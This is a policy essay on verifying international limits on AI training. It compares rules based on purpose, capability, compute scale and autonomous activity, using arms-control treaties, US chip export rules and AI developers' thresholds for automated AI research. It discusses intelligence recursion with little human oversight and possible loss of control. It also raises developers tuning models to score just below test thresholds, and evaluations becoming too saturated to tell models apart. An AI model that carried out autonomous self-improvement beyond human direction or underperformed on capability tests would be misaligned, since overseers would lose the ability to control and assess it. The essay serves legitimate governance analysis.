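# Purpose, capability or scale: what an agreement on AI training could verify

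## What inspectors of AI training would be asked to check

Verifying AI training means finding out whether a state and its companies keep to agreed limits on how they build AI models, using evidence that a distrustful rival would accept. No treaty sets such limits today, though researchers have drafted many. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals with concrete enforcement measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site inspectors. Most of those measures are for finding and monitoring chips. An earlier question is what an inspector should try to establish once inside the building.

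An inspector can learn little from the building itself, since a hall full of AI chips may be answering the public's questions to a chatbot or training the system that will design the next generation of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that inspections separate "destabilizing AI projects" from data centers that merely run consumer services. That is easy to ask for, but it is much less clear what an inspector should look at to tell the two apart.

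### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal belongs to a larger scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It starts from the fear that a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate every other state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no great power would accept this. Each would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, if the conflict escalated, by physical attack on the data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the scheme and stressed that it relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. States would make deterrence more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing where their limits lie, and opening their projects to some inspection, possibly with AI tools to help. The simplest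 version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification, because a state may otherwise mistake an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance and attack it.

The project that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja is an intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development." This excludes today's research, in which AI assists people. During a recursion, AI systems have broad license to design their successors, with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that managed this might get so far ahead that rivals could not catch up, or might lose control of what it had built. They also propose making recursion a red line that would lead to sabotage if crossed.

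"Destabilizing AI projects" is a looser phrase. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, objects that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define the phrase precisely, and quotes a later example from Hendrycks of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The example helps, but it describes something already under way, and an inspector may arrive months earlier, when there is only a model in training to see.

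Diplomacy has not reached the point of inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither measure requires anyone to inspect a data center, but an agreement to restrict training would.

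### How training works, and how to count it

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but which developers have not yet adapted to a particular use.

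In post-training, developers adapt the base model to particular uses. They may train it further on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. For mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer. Post-training has usually required less computation than pretraining but more human labor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use.

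The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations. One such operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers, is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Nobody has to count them one at a time. The total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its theoretical top speed that a chip actually achieves. It is always below 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

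100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is roughly 300 million billion billion operations.

The same arithmetic works on a real developer's records. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a far smaller language model, gives about 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining at 65.52 trillion operations a second per chip. At 3,600 seconds to the hour, that comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the developers' published figure. Post-training took only about 4,000 chip-hours and well under 1% of all the computation. The share would be different for a developer that relies more on reinforcement learning, but this one modest project gives some idea of how small a part of the whole the job-specific work can be.

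The *EngGPT2* chips ran at only 21% of their peak speed in pretraining. If the 100,000 chips in the worked example had also run at 21%, their total would have been about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half the first figure. So an inspector who counts the chips and the days correctly but doesn't check the utilization could be wrong about the total by a factor of two.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold on computation can refer to total operations (FLOP) or to processing speed (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s). The units look similar, but a limit on speed applies to the facility rather than to a training run. The cluster in the example has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster a tenth as fast could carry out the same run in 900 days at the same utilization.

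### Two runs with the same beginning

Suppose that two companies, in a country that has agreed to restrain automated AI research, each pretrain a model on exactly this scale, using the same data and code. One company declares its run as a coding assistant, and it does intend to sell one. The other wants a model to automate AI research by thinking up experiments, writing the software for them, running them, reading the results and designing a better model. Call these the coding run and the research run.

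The chips in the two buildings do the same work for 90 days. The companies' plans differ only afterwards, in post-training and in how they use the finished model. Even then, the plans may overlap a good deal, because much of AI research consists of writing software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, observes that much of the work of inspection is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors must identify which models, data and code a developer used so that they can run tests on them. In this pair, an inspector who did this perfectly for the pretraining stage would return from both buildings with the same list. Whether that list is enough to determine compliance depends on what the agreement prohibits.

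### Four possible objects of verification

The object of verification is the property an inspector must confirm to say whether a rule is kept. It is easy to confuse with the evidence for it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, for instance, lists several things one could verify: computing capacity, data and training practices, location, whether systems follow declared protocols, and whether a particular industry is using a system. An inspector could gather evidence on all of these and still need to know what it is supposed to prove. An agreement on automated AI research has four main candidates for the object of verification.

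*Purpose.* A purpose-based rule prohibits training intended for a stated end, such as automating AI research. The inspector has to determine what a run is for. The coding run ought to pass and the research run ought to fail, even though their chips, data and code match. They differ in the company's business plans, its instructions to staff, post-training that has not started yet, and what the managers intend. The declaration is also evidence, but it is weak, because the company behind the research run has an incentive to declare it as a coding assistant.

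*Capability.* A capability-based rule prohibits models that can do certain things, whatever their purpose. To check compliance, the inspector needs a model to test, a set of tasks and a pass mark. Both models break the rule if they can carry a research project from idea to result without help, even though the coding company's declaration was honest, and both comply if they can't. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives an example of such a rule for a different danger, which would prohibit training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber abilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that the inspector must be sure of having the right model, and that the test must protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is meant to measure. They regard this last requirement as a weak spot of a young science.

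In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on arms control, Ifft complains that officials use the word "capability" loosely, as when they call a country "capable" of making biological weapons, which is true of any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry. A capability-based rule for AI training is narrower. It concerns what one particular model does under test, rather than what a state could achieve if it committed its data centers to the task.

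*Scale.* A scale-based rule prohibits training above a set amount of computation, or requires a license for it. Inspectors would check how much computation each run has used, which is about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in both buildings. Both runs would exceed an illustrative limit of 10^26 FLOP, but neither would exceed a limit of 10^27. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose members are independent scientists, considers computing power attractive partly because it takes up physical space, so outsiders can detect it, and because it can be measured. Scher and Thiergart, however, say they use a threshold on pretraining only as a proxy. They would rather restrict dangerous development directly, but think AI safety is not yet understood well enough to base a verification plan on it.

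*Activity.* The activity-based rule in this case prohibits letting AI systems develop their successors without human direction. An inspector must ask what the AI systems are doing and who is directing them. During the 90 days of pretraining, the inspector might find no breach in either building, since people designed the runs and are supervising them. A breach would come later if either company put thousands of copies of its model, whether the research model or the coding assistant, to work on a successor without human direction. An inspector would therefore have to return after training to look at how each company uses its model. Inspectors would also need a boundary between assistance and full autonomy, because the definition of intelligence recursion depends on it.

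### Facts, verdicts and intentions

In arms control, inspectors usually do not decide whether a country has violated a treaty. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress, divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Satellites and inspectors do the monitoring. Analysts then use the data to work out what the other country is doing, though some of it always remains unclear. No one decides whether the country has complied until the evaluation stage, which Woolf describes as essentially political. Resolution is the government's response to that decision.

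Ifft makes the same distinction with fewer parts. Monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation. Verification, strictly speaking, means judging at the political level whether a party is meeting that obligation, although people commonly use "verification" for both. Inspection teams under the bilateral US treaties may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation," which makes their visits less confrontational. This limit also allows for verdicts that may need information from well beyond the site.

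Judging a party's intent is harder still. Ifft, writing in the mid-2000s, gave the example of Iran's nuclear program, where the dispute about intentions would remain even if everyone agreed on every fact. Negotiators can sometimes avoid the question of intent. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not a valid ground for requesting an inspection. The US view in the negotiations was that a state might prepare either to cheat or to be ready if it ever withdrew from the treaty.

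Inspectors of the two runs can observe, from meters and chip counts, that 100,000 chips in each building worked for 90 days. Whether the work exceeded a limit of 10^26 FLOP is a question of compliance, and someone has to decide which utilization figure to accept and whether later post-training counts towards the total. That one of the companies meant to automate AI research is an inference about people. A government can reach a verdict without that inference under a scale-based rule, or under a capability-based rule once the parties have agreed on the tests, but not under a purpose-based rule. An activity-based rule falls between these cases, because inspectors may find in the logs that copies of a model rewrote training code, but must still judge whether a manager who glanced at the results each Friday was "directing" them.

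The purpose of a run is also different from a state's intent to cheat. The company with the research run might deceive its own government, which would then be in breach without knowing it. Or the government might know all about the run and sincerely believe that the treaty permits it. Ifft attributes many past compliance disputes, though by no means all, to differing readings of treaty language, changes in technology or new developments.

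## The case for prohibiting a purpose

Of the four kinds of rule, only one based on purpose would distinguish the coding run from the research run during pretraining, when the companies differ only in their plans. If other states fear a plan to automate AI research, the most direct rule would prohibit that plan.

A purpose-based rule would also apply earlier than the red line Hendrycks and Khoja would draw at intelligence recursion. Recursion can begin only once a capable model exists, but a company that trains a model in order to start a recursion would break the rule on the first day of pretraining, months before there was a finished model to test.

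Most developers would lose nothing under a ban on a purpose. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the coding company would have to stop or apply for a license, though it only wants to sell a product. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, raised the same problem with export controls in a 2026 paper. He argued that they can't cover every transfer of widely applicable models and training data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

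A ban on a purpose would also remain useful for longer than a numerical limit. A limit on pretraining negotiated in 2024 would have missed much of the later progress from post-training and from computation during use. A ban on training intended to automate AI research would cover any method, including methods not yet invented.

Weapons negotiators faced a similar problem with chemicals and microbes, which factories and vaccine laboratories can use as well as armies. They adopted the general purpose criterion, which prohibits a substance unless its intended use, type and quantity fit permitted purposes.

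### How two treaties define a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons in Article II(1)(a) rather than listing them all.

The definition opens broadly, with "toxic chemicals and their precursors." A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. Under these words alone, the chlorine at a waterworks would count as a chemical weapon.

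The next clause exempts the waterworks: "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention." Article II lists four groups of such purposes: peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

Then comes a condition on the exception: "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." A state therefore needs both halves:

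exception applies = permitted purpose AND consistent types and quantities

This second half gives an inspector something to count. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of plastic a year and each tonne takes 0.4 tonnes of a toxic ingredient, so the plant needs 400 tonnes of the ingredient. If it buys 650, someone has to explain the other 250. An inspector can find that surplus with invoices and a weighbridge, without judging what the manager intends. If no peaceful explanation fits the surplus, the state loses the exception, even if nobody finds an order to fill shells.

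The older Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It went further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Article I covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the prohibition on these agents is therefore not absolute. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in quantities that the testing justifies.

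The test in that part of Article I is whether a justification exists for what the state holds. The word "intended" does not appear, and a justification is a little easier to argue about than a state of mind. But Article I also prohibits weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and there design has to substitute for intent. When Switzerland joined, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment these words covered, and the United States objected. According to the ICRC, the United States held that the prohibited items were those whose design showed that they could have no other use, or that they were intended to be capable of the prohibited use. The ICRC adds that few items would meet such criteria. AI chips certainly wouldn't, since the same chips can carry out both the coding run and the research run.

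A closed list of banned chemicals would not have worked, although it would have been simpler to enforce. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now an ingredient in common plastics. The drafters would have closed factories by listing it and permitted stockpiles by leaving it off. Chemists also keep making new compounds, so any list would have been out of date as soon as a weapons laboratory found something that wasn't on it. The negotiators had settled on the purpose criterion before the treaty was final, since a draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated it, has the same wording for Article II(1)(a).

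The criterion covered the 2018 poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, even though the attackers used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was then on none of the treaty's lists. The agent was a chemical weapon because it was toxic and nobody could point to a permitted purpose for it. States added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019, but they could condemn the attack without doing so.

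### What lists and declarations add

The chemical treaty has lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine where inspectors look and what states must report. Article II describes the listed chemicals as "identified for the application of verification measures." The general purpose criterion, rather than the schedules, determines what is illegal. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

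The Chemical Weapons Convention also puts numbers into its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The definition covers equipment and buildings for the final stage of making either a Schedule 1 chemical or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the state has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. That second test turns a question about purpose into one about demand, which an inspector can investigate by asking who buys the chemical. The definition excludes plants that can make less than 1 tonne a year. It also excludes plants that make the chemical only as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, provided it is no more than 3% of the output and the plant is open to declaration and inspection. The convention defines "production capacity" too, using test runs of the plant where those exist and its design where they don't.

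Declarations put a state's own account on record before inspectors arrive. *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, says a state must make its first declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The state must declare any chemical weapons and production facilities it has, its plans for destroying them, and any other facilities designed for developing such weapons, including laboratories. States also report on industrial plants that handle scheduled chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them. A false declaration is itself a breach, and it can be much easier to prove than an intention.

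None of this exists for biological weapons. The 1972 treaty set up no inspectorate, partly because the Soviet Union would not accept intrusive inspections on its territory. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, but a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, so the quantity found on the day of a visit proves little. The equipment is also much the same as that used to make vaccines and medicines. From 1995 states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk.

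The two treaties share nearly the same criterion, so the criterion can't explain why only one of them is verifiable. The chemical treaty also specifies things to count and provides inspectors to count them. An AI agreement could follow this model. States would prohibit training intended to automate AI research, whatever its size, and would separately agree that companies must declare every run above, say, 10^26 FLOP and open it to inspection. Like the chemical treaty's schedules, the threshold would determine what has to be declared and inspected. If it became outdated, inspectors might miss some prohibited runs, but those runs would still be illegal.

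### Purpose in the export rules for AI

Governments already apply purpose-based rules to AI, though in export control rather than in treaties. Brockmann's account for SIPRI describes a structure much like the chemical convention's. Authorities keep lists of goods, software and technology that need an export license because they meet certain technical specifications. "Catch-all" controls apply to unlisted items if they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, or to a military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls can cover a trained model or the data for training one.

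The control lists also refer to purpose. Software may need a license if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Brockmann thinks this would not cover most basic learning algorithms, because they have so many other uses. Training data can reveal more about purpose, because people select and label it with a goal in mind, and many arms producers commission their own data sets. He admits that this helps much less with models built for many applications. The base models from both example runs are of this kind.

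The clearest example of a purpose-based rule on AI training is American. The US Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In a policy statement of May 13, BIS (2025) told companies that they may need a license to supply advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of firms based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies if they have "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covers selling chips to a cloud provider, later transferring chips that the provider already owns, and any support by a US person that may assist the training.

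BIS can apply these rules without examining a training run, because they depend on what the supplier knew. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers may not "self-blind," or avoid finding out. BIS gave them warning signs to look for and checks to make on their customers. This guidance is not a regulation, but according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) it "confers 'knowledge'" on exporters, so those who have read it can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk.

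BIS does not appear to have withdrawn this guidance, although the rules around it have changed considerably. On the day of the statement, the department was also abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, which left companies unsure which older controls had survived. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that a 2023 license requirement still applied to subsidiaries of Chinese and other restricted companies wherever they were located. That is an end-user control, which depends on who receives the chips rather than on what they do with them. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The catch-all controls behind the 2025 statement do not depend on that rule, but the department has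 not made clear how the statement fits with the later changes.

BIS then issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in effect since November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or the other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the department's measure of chip power. An earlier BIS rule that year put chips such as Nvidia's H200 in a class rated below 21,000 units each. At 21,000 units each, about 570 chips would reach the threshold, less than 1% of the chips in either of the example buildings.

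BIS calls this an end-use control, but the main test is who rents the computing power and how much. Purpose still matters in an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers or videos to viewers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires a system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest. Systems that generate new content, such as coding assistants, do not qualify. Officials evidently wanted to spare harmless commerce, as defenders of purpose-based rules do, but they trusted a stated purpose only for a narrow kind of system that is hard to use for anything else. This is some evidence against relying on purpose alone for general models. The rule may change, since BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and WilmerHale doubts that the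 department has legal authority for all of it.

The November rule gives the defenders more support on changes of purpose. If a data center starts with permitted work and later turns to restricted work, the change counts as a new transfer and needs its own license, even if the operator had no part in buying the chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement. An AI agreement could treat models the same way, so that a company that declared a coding assistant and later decided to build on it for automated research would have to make a new declaration before starting.

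### If the label costs nothing

The obvious objection is that a company can lie about the purpose of its run. The company behind the research run could declare that it is training a coding assistant without changing any of its pretraining code. Suppose that one in 20 companies is secretly pursuing recursive self-improvement, and that all 20 declare a commercial product. Reading the declarations would not help an inspector identify the one that is lying. The honest companies would give up the research while the dishonest one continued, so the rule may help the dishonest one get ahead.

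Chemical companies can lie too, but their materials make lying harder. The plant in the earlier example can claim that its 250 surplus tonnes are ingredients for plastic, but the plastic will still be missing. A training run need not leave such a gap. The coding company used just as much computation for a genuine product, so the amount of computation is consistent with the research company's false label.

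American export controls show how much weaker checks on purpose can be than checks on capability. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. There is no equivalent test for purpose. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that applicants must affirm that the items are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use. Although BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, and applicants must describe how the recipient will screen its own customers, the check on purpose still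 relies mainly on the applicant's word.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls it "nearly impossible" to verify who uses American chips, or for what, once they are in China. It also points to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer. Nobody had to relabel anything in those cases, because a company can train a model for the public in good faith and the army can later buy tools based on it.

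Defenders of purpose-based rules have two replies. One is that a rule may be worth having even if inspectors can seldom prove a breach, because proof sometimes turns up by other means. In 1989 a defector told Britain about the Soviet biological weapons program, which was illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention. Large AI projects are also hard to run without telling people what they are for. Someone has to choose the post-training tasks, assign the engineers and justify the budget, and most of this leaves documents. If an engineer from the research run gave those documents to a rival government, they would prove a breach of a purpose-based rule but not of a 10^27 FLOP limit, since the run is well below it.

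This reply is partly right, but it makes enforcement depend on luck and on the courage of employees. It also assumes that there is a purpose to reveal. A company might pretrain a general model before deciding whether to sell it, use it for automated research, or both, and its documents would then show only that it had not decided. If a treaty prohibited only training "intended" for automated research, the company would not yet have broken it, and by the time it decided, the pretraining would be over.

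The other reply is better, but it depends on how negotiators write the rule. Under the chemical treaty, toxic chemicals count as weapons unless they fall under the exception, so a state with a suspicious stock has to explain it. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit all training above a certain size except for declared, permitted purposes. The company behind the research run would then have to support its label with matching customers, contracts, a product plan and a post-training budget. Lying would take more work, and each added document would give inspectors another chance to detect it.

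The November rule already works somewhat like this. A supplier has to ask the foreign data center about its customers. If the center won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, the refusal counts against the deal, and the government doesn't have to prove what the computing power was for.

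Even so, the burden of explanation works best on a company with no real business to show. A developer could sell its coding assistant to the public and also use it in-house to automate AI research, and it would have genuine contracts and customers to show. Counting quantities would expose this kind of double use with chemicals, because a tonne that goes into plastic can't also go into a chemical weapon, but a developer that sells access to a model still has the whole model.

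## The case for prohibiting a capability

A capability-based rule would catch a developer that sells its coding assistant and also uses it in-house to automate AI research. An inspector would test whether the model could finish a research project without help, and would not need to read the developer's contracts.

The case for such a rule is that a rival state is in danger if a model can automate AI research, whether or not anyone planned it. Suppose both models from the 90-day runs turn out to have this ability. The managers of the coding company are honest, but next month they might run short of money, sell the firm to someone more ambitious or receive an order from their own government. The company already has the model and 100,000 chips, so it could start automated research within days. A thief who copied the weights could do the same with enough chips, whatever the original declaration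 said. Defense planners have long preferred to prepare for what an opponent can do, because intentions are hard to know and can change quickly.

The rule also covers a company that has not yet decided how to use its model, because the finished model is illegal if it can do AI research. A very large model that forecasts the weather would be legal as long as it could not do AI research.

Under a capability-based rule, an honest coding company would lose a product it meant only to sell. Supporters of such a rule have to accept that, but they can point to missile control, where governments have accepted similar losses for almost 40 years.

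### A limit on range and payload

In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an understanding about what its members (now 35 countries) will export. It is a precedent for defining a capability but not for checking one, because it is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Its strictest category includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and members should nearly always refuse to export them. The weight is roughly that of a crude nuclear warhead, and the distance is about the shortest that would matter in a war between close neighbors. The presumption of refusal applies even if the buyer promises to carry only ordinary explosives.

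The regime defines range as the maximum distance a fully fueled rocket could fly on the trajectory that carries it furthest, ignoring any operating restrictions the owner has placed on it. Members also consider whether the owner could trade payload for range. A missile that carries a tonne for 250 km might carry half a tonne for more than 300 km, so members cannot rely on its advertised range.

Manufacturers build up to the limit. Russia designed the export version of its Iskander missile to carry 480 kg for 280 km, just below both limits. The early BrahMos, a joint Russian and Indian missile, had an advertised range of 290 km. After India joined the regime in 2016, the makers extended the range well past 300 km. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to score just below the pass mark, leaving room to improve it later.

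Space rockets are the regime's equivalent of the coding assistant, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way. The strict category therefore includes space launchers despite their peaceful purpose. Members also apply a second test, based on purpose, to missiles below the numerical limits. Since 1993 they have presumed that they will refuse to export a missile of any range if they have persuasive information that the buyer intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

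### The dispute over "designed"

The UN Security Council has used both kinds of wording for Iran. Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, prohibited any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons," including launches. Iran tested a missile called the Emad in October 2015, and that December a UN panel of experts concluded that the test had violated the resolution. The panel judged capability by the Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds, a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg, so it did not need to know what Iran meant the Emad to carry.

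The Council had already agreed on a replacement, Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers and took effect in January 2016. It called upon Iran not to undertake activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons." When Iran tested more missiles that March, the United States, Britain, France and Germany objected that these were inherently capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran replied that it had no nuclear weapons and wanted none, and so had not designed any missile to carry them. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said he had spent about seven months negotiating the word "designed."

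Russia supported Iran, partly on different grounds. In Resolution 1929 the Council had stated what Iran "shall not" do, but in the new resolution it only "called upon" Iran, and the Russian ambassador argued that a state cannot violate a call. This weaker wording would have made enforcement harder even if the Council had kept "capable." But adding "designed" also changed the evidence an accuser needed. Radar can track how far a missile flies, but its design history is in archives and engineers' memories. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency had described documents about fitting a new payload into the nose of an Iranian missile, the Shahab-3. Such documents are good evidence of design, but Iran said these were forgeries.

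The missile clause of Resolution 2231 lapsed in October 2023 with the argument unresolved. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the "snapback" procedure to restore the older sanctions, and the Council did not vote to stop it. Resolution 1929, with its wording "capable of," came back on September 28, 2025. Iran, Russia and China consider the snapback legally void and maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. The governments now disagree about which resolution applies, as well as about what the missiles are for.

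A state with a large software industry would probably press negotiators of an AI agreement to prohibit models "designed to automate AI research" rather than models able to do it, because that wording would protect its coding assistants. The wording would also bring back all the problems of proving a purpose.

### Where developers draw the line for AI research

Range and payload are physical quantities. The ability to automate AI research is harder to define, but the leading AI companies have tried to set thresholds for it in voluntary policies for managing the risks of their own models. If a model crosses one of these thresholds, the policies mostly call for stronger security, monitoring or reporting. OpenAI's policy goes further at its highest level, requiring the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the standard for that level. Anthropic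 once committed to pausing development if its protections were inadequate, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, says a model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

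Anthropic means by this that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the old rate. Progress compounds, so the numbers grow quickly. In the policy's example, a developer normally increases its computation threefold in a year and also gets three times as much out of each operation:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81

At double the rate, the developer would achieve the 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input may bring less than twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this distinction in April, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could refer to either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity.

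The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it can improve itself recursively through fully automated research. OpenAI would accept either of two indicators of this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

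The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if Google has used it to speed up AI development, with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." It reaches the second if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at about the same total cost. Google's November 2025 safety report placed Gemini 3 Pro, then its strongest model, below both.

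All three companies therefore test both what a model can do and what has happened since people started using it. Only the first test suits a capability-based rule, because a measured acceleration is evidence that a model already had the ability, perhaps for months.

Anthropic's capability test also takes cost into account. A model that could replace every researcher, but at ten times their cost, would be below the threshold. It could cross the threshold later, without any new training, because computation became cheaper. A treaty with a similar cost condition would require inspectors to keep checking models they had already found to be below the threshold.

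### A verdict that lasted six weeks

So far, no model has been found to cross these lines. Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not. It published its next report, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests. This one reports that the new model "remains far from substituting" for Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and that the company's measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration."

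Anthropic has openly acknowledged that such findings are uncertain. In February it wrote that confidently ruling out its earlier AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. In the summer, *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated," meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and that Anthropic was "going on vibes."

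On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, after spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's broader range for the true acceleration as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty.

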